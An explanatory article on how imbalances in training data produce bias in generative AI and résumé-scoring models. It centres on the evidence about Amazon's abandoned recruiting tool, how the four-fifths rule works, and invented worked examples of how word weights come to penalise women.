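# How training data shapes bias in generative AI, and what the Amazon recruiting tool shows

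## How models learn from data, and what counts as bias

Generative AI is software that produces new text or images. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a large collection of text, images or records that people mostly made for other purposes. Imbalances in the corpus can reappear in the model's output. If most of the engineers in a corpus are men, the model tends to write "he" for an engineer and to draw a man when asked for a picture of one. Researchers call such results bias, though they do not all define the word the same way. The usual example is an experimental recruiting program at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". That program scored résumés and did not generate text or images, so its relevance to generative AI depends on how each kind of model learns.

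### Learning from examples

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. A computer feeds the model an example, compares the model's answer with the recorded answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and then repeats this with the next example. In symbols, the goal is to find a function f that makes the average of J(f(x), y) over the examples in the corpus as small as possible, where x is the input, y is the recorded answer and J is a penalty for the mismatch between f(x) and y. No step in this procedure checks whether y was fair or whether the corpus resembles the world.

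For a résumé scorer, x is a résumé and y is a label, the outcome someone recorded for that applicant, such as "hired" or "not hired", or a recruiter's rating from one to five. The trained scorer gives each new résumé a number that estimates which label past applicants with similar résumés received. This is narrower than an estimate of how good the applicant is.

A language model needs no such labels. Its corpus is running text, and each word serves as the answer to the words before it. Given "The nurse said that", the model computes a probability for every possible next word-piece: perhaps 0.3 for "she", 0.05 for "he", and the rest spread over thousands of others. The software draws one word-piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. An image generator learns from pictures with captions, and produces a picture to fit a caption that a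 user types. Because chance enters every time, one picture of a male engineer is weak evidence of anything; testers have to generate many and count. A corpus of this sort also has no column marked "hired". What a language model picks up about women and engineering comes from how people wrote about them, and not from a verdict on any applicant. (The two uses can meet, since an employer may ask a language model to rate a résumé.)

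The models behind chatbots learn in two main stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, is the next-word-piece exercise just described. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Few developers publish their data for both stages, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole course of training for one family of the institute's models. The institute pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion word-pieces, then added 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and up to 100 billion more to help the models handle long documents. The larger of the two reasoning models took about 56 days to train, with 47 spent on the base model and nine on post-training.

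*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built to test whether a given text was in a model's training data, defines the three steps of post-training in that family. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-word exercise on pairs of prompts and suitable responses. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and makes responses like the chosen one more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours answers that pass a fixed check, such as whether a sum is correct. The preference step brings back something close to a label, because a person or another model has judged which response is better, and that judge may have leanings too. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so even a base model is not purely a product of found text.

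### Three faults that "bad data" runs together

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe two hypothetical engineers. One is building a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women until she has as many of women as of men, and the detector improves. Her colleague is building a model to predict whether job candidates are suitable, based on ratings people gave earlier candidates, and its predictions seldom favor women. He tries the same fix, gathering many more records of women, but the results don't change.

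The smile detector had too few women to learn from, and real datasets have the same problem. About 45% of the 1.2 million labelled pictures in ImageNet, a standard dataset, came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a model trained on ImageNet recognised a "bridegroom" less well in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. A representative sample does not necessarily fix this. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people contains about 50 of its members and 950 others, and an average computed for the 50 has a margin of error more than four times as wide as one computed for the 950.

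Other corpora include plenty of text about the group in question, but that text is lopsided. For example, a corpus could have as many sentences about women as about men, but those about women could mostly concern looks and family, while those about men mostly concern work. Adding more sentences of the same kind would not weaken the association. Generative models are especially prone to this fault because they are trained to reproduce the patterns in their text.

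A model can learn bias from the outcomes on record. Suppose past raters marked 60 of every 100 capable men as suitable, but only 40 of every 100 equally capable women. A model trained on the records of 100 capable women learns a rate of roughly 40%, and with 10,000 records it learns the same rate more precisely. Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias, because the rating stands in for an ability that nobody measured directly, and does so differently for women and men. Arrest records are a flawed measure of crime for the same reason when police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Careless rating that affects everyone equally does much less damage, since random errors tend to cancel out as the data grow.

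All of these faults can occur in the same corpus, but a corpus without them can still cause problems. A haulage firm that refused for decades to employ women as drivers may have perfectly accurate records of who drove its lorries. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, which they say remains even when the sampling and measurement are perfect. Whether a model should reproduce such a pattern is a question about values, which checking the records more carefully will not answer.

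Not every fault begins in the training data. Suresh and Guttag also list using one model for groups in which the same input means different things, using a model for a task it was not built for, and testing a model on data that leaves people out. Their example of the last is face analysis. Only 4.4% of the pictures in one widely used test set showed darker-skinned women, so a program could get every one of those pictures wrong and still score above 95%.

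### Who gets the interview, and how a group appears

Bias can cause two main kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when people in some group lose an opportunity or a resource, such as an interview, a loan or a flat. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with a search engine that disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records when people searched for African American names. The advertisements spread a stereotype, which is representational harm, and would also cause allocative harm if a lender turned down an applicant because of them.

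A résumé scorer can deny thousands of people an interview without depicting anyone, while an image generator mostly does harm through how it depicts people. A language model can do either, depending on whether someone asks it for a shortlist or a story. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds a further category, quality of service, for systems that work worse for some users, and connects all of these harms to imbalances in both pretraining and post-training data.

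Portrayal is the harder of the two to measure. It is easy to record whether an applicant gets an interview, but researchers still disagree about which outputs count as representational harm and how to count them. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does, such as producing a stereotype, from the effect this has on people. A tester can observe the output directly but needs a separate study to measure the effect.

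### Selection rates and paired résumés

The basic quantity for allocation is the selection rate, the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a scorer selects 60 of the men and 21 of the women for interviews. The rates are 30% and 21%, a difference of nine percentage points.

US employment law has traditionally used the ratio of selection rates instead. Adverse impact means a markedly lower selection rate for one protected group than for another. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, set a threshold in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Enforcement agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). Here the ratio is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70, which is below 0.80. Four more interviews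 for women would raise it to 0.83, above the threshold.

| Men selected | Women selected | Difference | Ratio | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 9 points | 0.70 | Yes |
| 180 of 200 (90%) | 81 of 100 (81%) | 9 points | 0.90 | No |
| 5 of 10 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 25 points | 0.50 | Yes |
| 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) | 3 points | 0.90 | No |

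The same nine-point gap fails the test when few people are selected and passes when most are. The guidelines treat the threshold as a rule of thumb. In the third row, with 14 applicants, selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and the guidelines allow for differences based on such small numbers. The last row passes, but a gap of that size among 20,000 applicants is almost certainly not due to chance. The guidelines let agencies find adverse impact in differences too small to fail the test if they are significant both statistically and in practice. They also make allowance for an employer whose special recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

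The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. According to the Justice Department's summary, the office objected that holding employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent pressed them to discriminate by race. The commission then scheduled the guidelines for repeal, with a final rule planned for November 2026 and effective from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Repeal would not change Title VII, and private plaintiffs could still sue over disparate impact. The ratio is a useful calculation whether or not the guidelines are repealed.

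In a paired-résumé audit, the tester submits two copies of a résumé that differ only in one cue, such as the name at the top. Any consistent difference in treatment across many such pairs is therefore due to that cue.

An audit of names and a comparison of selection rates can give different results. A scorer that ignores names but deducts points for a year out of work passes the name audit. If more women than men among the applicants have spent a year at home with a child, it still selects women at a lower rate, because the employment gap acts as a proxy, a feature that carries information about sex without naming it. Selection rates can also differ because the applicants differ in experience or training, and the rates alone do not show which explanation is right.

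### Biased compared with what?

Someone has to choose a standard for judging the result of any of these measurements. Three standards are common. Under equal treatment, changing the cue should not change the result. Under the second standard, the output should match the people who actually hold the job. Under the third, the output should be split half and half.

Suresh and Guttag use chief executives as an example. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. If an image generator produced pictures of 100 chief executives and 15 were women, that would be three times their share of Fortune 500 chief executives, but 35 fewer than an even split. The count also wouldn't show whether the generator treats men and women equally. A tester would have to request male and female chief executives separately and compare the images to see whether, for instance, the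 women look younger or have smaller offices.

Suppose a company looking for a chief executive receives applications from 950 men and 50 women with similar qualifications, and a scorer shortlists 19 men and one woman. Both selection rates are 2%, and the shortlist happens to match the workforce exactly. If swapping the names changes no score, the scorer also meets the standard of equal treatment. The shortlist is still nine women short of an even split. But a shortlist of ten men and ten women would select 20% of the women and about 1% of the men, which fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. No scorer can therefore meet both the even-split standard and the four-fifths rule with this pool.

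Equal treatment seems to be the best standard when a real applicant could lose something. It gives less guidance for a picture of a fictional chief executive, which could reflect either who holds the job now or who could hold it. Suresh and Guttag would leave that choice to the people it affects, and they note that Google had changed its image results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women.

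Another way to measure bias is to compare a model's output with its training data. If women are 15% of the chief executives in the training images but only 5% of those in the generated images, the model has made the imbalance worse, which researchers call bias amplification. They can detect it without deciding what the right share of women would be, but they need access to the training data.

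## The Amazon recruiting tool: what is known and what is not

Amazon published neither its recruiting program's scores nor the data behind them, so nobody outside the company can compare the two. Almost everything the public knows about the program comes from one news report, Jeffrey Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Reuters published it on 10 October 2018, more than a year and a half after the project had ended. The account came from five people familiar with the work, who spoke on condition of anonymity.

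### The program and its faults

Amazon began building the program in 2014. Cheap computing power was drawing many companies to machine learning, and Amazon was about to hire many more people. Its worldwide headcount more than tripled between June 2015 and the Reuters report, to 575,700. The company set up a team at its engineering hub in Edinburgh, and the team grew to around a dozen people. Its goal was to build software that could crawl the web quickly and pick out people worth recruiting. One of Dastin's sources said that the company wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and "spit out the top five", whom Amazon would then hire.

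The program gave candidates one to five stars. It consisted of 500 models, each for a particular kind of job in a particular place, and the team taught each model to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The team trained the models on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the program did not treat men and women alike when rating candidates for software developer jobs and other technical posts. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as the ability to write various kinds of code. It favoured candidates who used verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", so these verbs acted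 as proxies for sex.

Amazon then edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. That left tens of thousands of other terms, any of which might carry some of the same information. The sources told Dastin that the models might still sort people in another discriminatory way. By early 2017 executives had lost hope for the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team.

### Poor recommendations as well as biased ones

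The program also did its job badly. According to Dastin's sources, problems with the underlying data caused it to often recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random by the time Amazon shut the project down. The technology news site Verdict reported that Amazon gave up the project for several reasons, including its failure to find strong candidates. How much each problem influenced the executives' decision is not public, but a program that recommended the wrong people would have been no use to Amazon even if it had treated men and women identically.

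Results can be almost random and also biased against women, as an invented example shows. Suppose a scorer rates 100 résumés at random, anywhere between one and five stars, and 20 of them contain the word "women's". On average, one of those 20 will reach the top five, which is a fair share. If the scorer then takes half a star off each of the 20, none of them can score above 4.5, while on average ten of the other 80 will. In more than 99 out of 100 such draws, the entire top five will come from those 80, even though the scores are still unrelated to ability.

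Amazon's penalty may have been larger or smaller than half a star. Dastin's sources gave no figure.

### How good the evidence is

Dastin did not attribute every detail to all five people, and some of the best-known details rest on a single person.

| Detail | Who told Dastin |
|---|---|
| Scores of one to five stars | Some of the five |
| Lower scores for graduates of two women's colleges | People familiar with the matter |
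| Preference for verbs such as "executed" | One person |
| Recruiters looked at the recommendations | The sources as a group |
| Unqualified candidates and near-random results | The sources as a group |
| A reduced version remained in use | One person |
| A new team had formed in Edinburgh | One other person |

The sentence about the word "women's", which nearly every retelling repeats, has no attribution of its own. The next sentence, about the colleges, has one that probably covers both sentences.

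The main account is credible because it is specific and came from several people who knew the project. Reuters also gave Amazon the chance to reply, and the company disputed only how recruiters had used the program. But Amazon's refusal to comment on the technology's problems does not confirm them. The sources were recalling work that had ended well over a year earlier, and readers cannot tell how many had seen the models' workings and how many had heard about the faults from colleagues. Amazon published no code, data or error rates that would let anyone check. It is reasonable to accept that the program penalised signs that a candidate was a woman. The preference for "executed" and "captured" is also plausible, but this often-repeated detail rests on one person's recollection, which is weak evidence.

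### Whether recruiters used it

In the version that Arab News published as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Amazon declined to comment on the program and affirmed its commitment to workplace diversity and equality. In the later Reuters version, the company also said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin noted that Amazon did not elaborate and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the program's recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters did so when searching for new hires but never relied on the rankings alone.

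Both accounts could be true. Recruiters might have looked through a ranked list for ideas and then assessed each person separately, and Amazon might not count the first step as evaluating anyone. The list might also have included people who had never applied, since the team's goal was to find candidates on the web. However, Dastin also described the program as reviewing applicants' résumés. Verdict reported that Amazon had used the tool only in trials.

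A trial can still affect people if recruiters act on its results. A woman whom the program ranked 60th might never have heard from Amazon, and she would have had no rejection to complain about. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Dastin that suing over automated hiring could be very hard because candidates might never know that an employer had used it. Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that any particular woman lost a job because of the program.

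The same gap limits the case's use as a legal example. The trade publication HR Brew (2023) used it to explain disparate impact, the part of US discrimination law that concerns unequal results regardless of intent. The program fits the idea, but the usual calculation needs selection rates, and nobody has published how many men and women the program rated or how many of each it recommended. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's could have been 0.5 or 0.95, so we can't tell whether the program would have failed the four-fifths rule.

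### The missing label and other gaps

Amazon never disclosed what the models were learning to predict, which is the most important missing detail. Dastin reported that they learned from patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, which describes the inputs but not the label. The label could have been whether Amazon hired the person, whether a recruiter offered an interview, what rating an interviewer gave, or how well the person later performed in the job. The five-star scale does not identify the label, because a program can convert almost any prediction into stars. The models may also have had no such label and simply scored new résumés by their resemblance to old ones.

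The answer affects what the case can show about Amazon's recruiters. If the label was "hired", the penalty suggests that applicants with "women's" on their résumés were hired less often than otherwise similar applicants. If the models only measured resemblance to past résumés, they could have penalized the word because few of those résumés contained it, even if recruiters had treated every woman fairly. The Reuters report fits either explanation, so it doesn't establish whether Amazon's recruiters discriminated against women.

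Many writers have assumed what the missing label was without saying so. Two days after the Reuters report, Goodman's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* explained the penalty on the two colleges by supposing that few of Amazon's existing engineers had attended them. That assumes the tool compared applicants with employees, whereas Dastin wrote of résumés from applicants. *AI Bias Against Women Scales Existing Inequalities* (Cross, 2026) describes the corpus as a decade of "male-skewed hiring data". It may have been, but résumés sent to a company become hiring data only when someone attaches a record of what the company decided.

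Other gaps would matter to anyone trying to learn from the engineering:

- The share of the résumés that came from women. Dastin reported only that most came from men, and Amazon did not disclose the split between men and women even among its technical staff.
- The number of the 500 models that penalised women. The report mentions software development and other technical posts, and leaves open whether the models for warehouse managers or accountants had the same fault.
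- The test that revealed the problem, and whether Amazon repeated it after the edit.
- The method of the edit. Deleting a term from a model's vocabulary and then retraining is different from setting that term's weight to zero in a finished model, because retraining lets other terms take over its role.

### How it became the standard example

The story was appealing because employers rarely reveal how their software scores applicants, which left few public examples, and because this one involved a famous company and a single word that needs no technical explanation. Teachers and writers on employment repeated it, and several of them changed it in the retelling.

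*Automated Hiring at Amazon* (Wicks, Budd and colleagues, 2021) is a teaching case for the University of Virginia's Darden business school about an invented director of recruitment and the tool she developed. In the story, the people hired through the tool perform exceptionally well, but almost all of them are men. The publisher labels the case as fictionalised, but it departs from the Reuters account in two important ways. Reuters reported that the program often recommended unqualified people, and none of its sources mentioned anyone who got a job through it. The case also presents a choice between good results and fair ones that the evidence suggests Amazon did not face.

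Retellings have also simplified the ending. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says the company gave up because it could not be sure that the program would not learn new ways to discriminate, and leaves out the near-random recommendations. According to *AI bias*, a handout for a course at Masaryk University in spring 2024, the program went on discriminating after Amazon tried to fix it. Dastin's sources described that only as a risk. His report does not say whether the preference for "executed" and "captured" was found before or after the attempted fix, so it does not establish that the discrimination continued.

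The most common mistake concerns the year. HR Insider, a Canadian publisher of guidance for employers, and Cross both say Amazon ended the program in 2018. Ryan Zhang, writing for the employment-law blog On Labor, says the company unveiled it that year. In fact Amazon started work in 2014, knew about the bias by 2015 and had disbanded the team by early 2017. The news broke in 2018. The wrong date matters because it suggests that Amazon dropped the program under public pressure, when its own staff had found the bias about three years before the public heard of it. *The Algorithmic Gender Bias*, a teaching page from about early 2026, draws a lesson about "uncritical trust in automation". That warning is sensible in general, but it fits Amazon poorly because the company found the bias itself and then abandoned the program.

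More recently, writers have linked the case to generative AI. HR Insider uses it as the example in a guide to avoiding discrimination when using ChatGPT. Prentice (2025), in *A.I. & Fairness*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, discusses Amazon and then says generative AI is "also plagued by racial and gender bias", citing separate research on three generative tools, including the image generator DALL-E 2. *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (The AI Downside, August 2026) cites Amazon's program and a test of large language models in the same sentence, both as proof that hiring software discriminates.

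The Amazon program scored résumés and did not generate text, though a reader could easily conclude from such pairings that it was a sort of early chatbot. Amazon had disbanded the team more than five years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to both Amazon and the sources, the program did not decide applications by itself. The comparison with generative AI may still be useful, but most retellings give no argument for it.

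The story is now being retold with generative AI too. Cross's article, published in October 2026, opens with a note, apparently left behind by a language model, about repairing the page's code and applying "all editing rules". The summary below the note gives the wrong year for the end of Amazon's program.

The University of Edinburgh's advice on bias in generative AI, published in March 2026, does not mention the Amazon case. One of its examples is a hypothetical system for summarising CVs, which has balanced training data and works well in tests. Employers then use the summaries to decide whom to hire, a task nobody had trained or tested the system for, and the results are biased. This example is closer to how an office might use a chatbot today, and it also shows that bias can have causes other than training data.

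### Amazon's later hiring software

Amazon kept pursuing automated hiring after it disbanded the team. One of Dastin's sources said in 2018 that the company still used a "much-watered down version" of the program for simple chores, such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said that a new team had formed in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

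Four years later, in 2022, Vox's technology section, Recode, reported on a more ambitious Amazon system called Automated Applicant Evaluation, which was described in a leaked company paper from 2021. According to Recode's description, quoted in the recruiting trade publication ERE, the system predicted which applicants for certain corporate and warehouse jobs would succeed and moved them straight to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. Many people picture the 2014 program as software that chose people without human involvement, but that description fits the later system much better.

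More is known about the later system's training data. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Amazon’s Sexist Hiring Bot is Back with a Twist*, Amazon trained it on current employees' performance reviews, their résumés and the assessments they had taken when they applied. The company had reportedly already used it to hire software developers, technical programme managers and medical representatives for its warehouses. The magazine describes it as a revival of the old program, and ERE also calls the earlier program a previous version. Neither gives evidence that the new system reused any of the old models, and the two systems' training data appear to have been quite different.

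The leaked paper claimed that the system was about as precise as the manual process and was "not evidencing adverse impact". Precision would normally mean the share of selected applicants who turned out to be suitable. If suitability was judged from performance reviews, the precision figure would not reveal any bias in the managers' ratings. ERE raised a similar worry, that the software would reproduce any bias in earlier human decisions. The claim about adverse impact is more directly relevant because it concerns who gets selected. But it came from an internal assessment by the company that built the system, and neither ERE nor Analytics India Magazine gives the selection rates behind it.

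Amazon has since described such technology as a remedy for bias. *Embracing Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Accelerate Progress*, an undated company page about inclusion, claims that technology is already helping Amazon to "inspect and remove potential bias" from its handling of staff and applicants. Amazon also now sells hiring software to other employers. On 28 April 2026 its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released a trial version of a product for companies that hire in large numbers. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026), software agents interview candidates by voice at any hour, test and score them, and recruiters then review the scores and transcripts.

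Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS, said candidates would know that AI was screening them (CGTN, 2026). Pasquale DeMaio, the vice president responsible for the product line, told TechTarget (*Amazon Connect Talent*) that AWS had based the product on Amazon's own AI hiring systems, and described the AI as "less judgmental" than people. The article does not identify those systems. Automated Applicant Evaluation could be among them, but a link to the models that Amazon abandoned in 2017 seems unlikely.

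Unlike the Edinburgh program, Connect Talent generates language. It also keeps recruiters from seeing names and résumés. Quartz (2026) reported that they receive anonymised scores and transcripts, which should make it harder for a recruiter to favour men over women at that stage. This does less to prevent bias in the scores, because the software processes each candidate's speech, and a voice often indicates a person's sex. AWS promises employers "consistent objectivity", but a scorer can be consistent and still biased, for example if it takes half a star off every résumé containing the word "women's". The AWS announcement gives no selection rates for men and women.

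## How a résumé scorer comes to penalise a word

Amazon's models are private, so nobody outside the company can trace how they came to mark down the word "women's". A much simpler, invented scorer shows how such a penalty can arise and what must be true of the past records for that to happen. It gives each word a weight and rates a résumé by adding up the weights of its words. Amazon's models may have worked quite differently.

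### A weight for each word

To find a word's weight, the scorer compares the past applicants whom the employer hired with those it turned down:

weight = ln[P(word | hired) / P(word | not hired)]

Here P(word | hired) is the share of successful applicants' résumés that contain the word, P(word | not hired) is the same share for unsuccessful applicants, and ln is the natural logarithm. A word equally common in both groups gives a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so it doesn't affect the score. A weight of −0.69 halves an applicant's estimated odds of being hired (the chance of being hired divided by the chance of being rejected), and a weight of +0.69 doubles them.

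Suppose 8,500 men and 1,500 women have applied for engineering jobs. The word "women's" appears on 300 of the women's résumés (20%) and on none of the men's. The scorer has no record of anyone's sex.

In Case A, the employer hires 10% of the men and 10% of the women. Of the 1,000 applicants hired, 30 have "women's" on their résumés, as do 270 of the 9,000 rejected. The word appears on 3% of the résumés in both groups, so its weight is zero. Men make up 85% of the hires, but they also make up 85% of the rejections, so their majority among the hires doesn't lower the word's weight.

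In Case B, the employer still hires 10% of the men but only 5% of the women, who are just as capable. "Women's" now appears on 15 of 925 successful résumés (1.6%) and 285 of 9,075 unsuccessful ones (3.1%). The word's weight is about −0.66, which cuts an applicant's estimated odds almost in half.

In Case C, hiring is as even as in Case A, but the engineers score a new résumé by how much more it resembles those of past hires than a wider pool of profiles collected from the web. Half the people in that pool are women, and 10% of the profiles contain "women's", compared with 3% of the hires' résumés. The weight on the word is ln(0.03/0.10), or about −1.20. This is nearly twice the penalty in Case B, even though the employer treated men and women alike. If the engineers had compared the hires with all 10,000 applicants instead, the weight would have been zero.

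| Case | Hiring rates | Comparison group | "Women's" among hires | "Women's" in comparison group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% of men, 10% of women | Rejected applicants | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0 |
| B | 10% of men, 5% of women | Rejected applicants | 1.6% | 3.1% | −0.66 |
| C | 10% of men, 10% of women | Half-female pool | 3.0% | 10.0% | −1.20 |

The penalty therefore comes from a label that is worse for women, or from a comparison group with a higher proportion of women than the hires. A shortage of women among the applicants does not create the penalty by itself, but it can make an existing one larger. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women had applied in Case B, with the same unequal hiring rates, the penalty would have been smaller, with a weight of −0.43.

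The arithmetic also explains why a scorer that penalises "women's" would penalise the names of women's colleges too. Any term that only women use gets the same weight, −0.66 in Case B and −1.20 in Case C, whether it appears on 300 résumés or, apart from chance variation, on 30.

### Which case fits Amazon

Dastin attributed the bias to models learning from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The same is true in Case A, where the word carries no penalty, so this doesn't fully explain the bias.

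Reuters identified neither the label nor the comparison group, so its report fits both Case B and Case C. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) give an account that matches Case B, in which Amazon's program learned from hiring records that men were more likely to get the job. Goodman's account, in which the software looked for résumés like those of existing engineers, is closer to Case C.

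Two details in the Reuters report are weak hints about which comparison group the team used. The team wanted to find candidates on the web, and web profiles would have made a natural comparison group, as in Case C. But the models gave little weight to common coding skills, which suggests a comparison among IT applicants. If 90% of hires and 90% of rejected applicants can program, the skill has a weight of zero. Against a general pool in which 5% can program, its weight would be ln(0.90/0.05), or about +2.9, far larger than any penalty in the example. However, much text software automatically discounts common terms, which could also explain the low weight.

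### Why deleting the word fails

In the invented scorer, the simplest version of Amazon's edit is to set the weight of "women's" to zero. That helps the 300 women whose résumés contain the word, but not the other 1,200.

Suppose "executed" appears on 30% of men's résumés and 10% of women's. In Case B, it then appears on 28.4% of successful résumés and 26.9% of unsuccessful ones, and its weight is about +0.055. The weight is positive only because men use the word more often and the employer favoured men. A word with the opposite pattern, on 30% of women's résumés and 10% of men's, gets a weight of −0.12.

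A weight of 0.055 is tiny, but such weights add up over the hundreds of words in a résumé. With 60 words like "executed", the average man uses 18 of them and the average woman six. The difference of 12 words is worth 12 × 0.055, or 0.66, as much as the original penalty on "women's". The average woman now scores that much lower than the average man, whether or not she was ever in a women's chess club. Amazon's models covered about 50,000 terms, far more than the 60 in this example.

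With 120 such words, the average gap doubles to 1.32, and the scorer rates men's odds at about 3.7 times women's, compared with 2.1 times in the hiring records of Case B. This bias amplification happens because the scorer counts each word as separate evidence, even though all of them carry the same information about sex.

More careful methods fit all the weights together, which avoids the double counting but makes deletion less reliable in another way. If many of the women who mention a women's club also attended a women's college, the model splits the penalty between "women's" and the college's name. If an engineer then deletes "women's" and retrains the model, the penalty on the college's name can grow to include the deleted word's share.

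Many weak proxies can together reveal a writer's sex. With equal numbers of men and women, someone who guessed from "executed" alone would be right 60% of the time. With 60 such words, each used independently of the others, they would be right more than 95% of the time. Real words overlap in meaning and tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower. Researchers have measured it in several kinds of text.

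### Biographies without names or pronouns

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues ran what became the standard early test in *Bias in Bios* (2019). They collected 397,340 short English biographies, covering 28 occupations, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which gave the person's job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. They gave one version of each classifier all the remaining text, and another version the same text without first names, titles such as "Mrs" and pronouns such as "she".

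With the full text, the simplest classifier, which used only the presence or absence of each word, recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test and 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would have started with a list even more male than the profession. Across occupations, the fewer women there were, the worse the classifier did at recognising them, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

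Removing the names, titles and pronouns narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but the correlation fell only to 0.74. De-Arteaga and colleagues then trained new classifiers to guess sex from the stripped biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. These classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the most complex of the occupation classifiers, the word "women" had more influence after the pronouns were removed than before. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal that she is a woman.

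Nobody had rated these people unfairly, and their recorded occupations were presumably correct. The bias arose much as in Case C. The classifier had to distinguish surgeons from people in 27 other occupations, many with a far higher share of women, so it counted any sign that the writer was a woman as evidence against "surgeon". The test involved recognising occupations, not scoring résumés for hiring, but it shows that accurate labels are not enough to prevent such a penalty.

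### A scorer with a known bias

With real records, researchers can rarely tell how much of a gap in scores comes from biased labels, because they don't know what the unbiased labels would have been. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, solved this by using synthetic applicants. Their testbed, FairCVtest, has 24,000 profiles, divided evenly between men and women, with the same distribution of education, experience and languages for both. The researchers used a fixed formula to score those merits, then created a biased version by subtracting a penalty from the women's scores. They trained small neural networks on one version or the other.

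Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the distribution of scores each network gave to men and the one it gave to women. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate.

| Scores used in training | Information about sex | Divergence between men's and women's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Stated | Near zero |
| Biased | Stated | 0.452 |
| Biased | None | Near zero |
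| Biased | Face photograph only | 0.171 |

A gap appeared only when the network learned from biased scores and had some way to tell men from women. Another network, trained to recognise individual faces, processed the photographs first, and neither network was trained to identify sex. There were equal numbers of men and women throughout, but this did not protect women from the biased scores.

Among the three networks trained on biased scores, the one with no information about sex had the largest training error, because it could not reproduce the penalty. The one that was given each applicant's sex had the smallest error and the widest gap. An engineer who judged the networks only by how well they matched the recorded scores would have picked the most discriminatory one.

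The third row of the table suggests that deletion would work if it could be complete. A later experiment came close to complete deletion. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, gave each synthetic applicant a short biography from the *Bias in Bios* collection and used the language models BERT and RoBERTa to turn the text into numbers for a scorer. With BERT, women made up 51.4% of the top 500 candidates when the scores were unbiased and 30.6% when they were biased. The biased shortlist also included fewer of the candidates who belonged on it, 71.2% instead of 78.2%.

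The researchers then looked for the words that most influenced the biased scorer. For women, these included "husband", "children" and "family". They blanked out the flagged words and the names, then retrained the scorer on the same biased scores. Women's share of the top 500 rose to 49.2%, and the shortlist included slightly more of the best candidates than before.

This is the best evidence that deletion can succeed, but the conditions were favourable. The biographies were short, and by design nothing else in a profile differed between men and women. The researchers also used the scorer to identify which words to remove. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) used the same synthetic applicants but removed only explicit signs of sex, such as names, pronouns and titles. It tested nine models that turn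 text into numbers, some much newer than BERT. Classifiers guessed sex correctly for at least 96.9% of applicants from the original text, and still did so for 74.5% to 80.2% after the removals.

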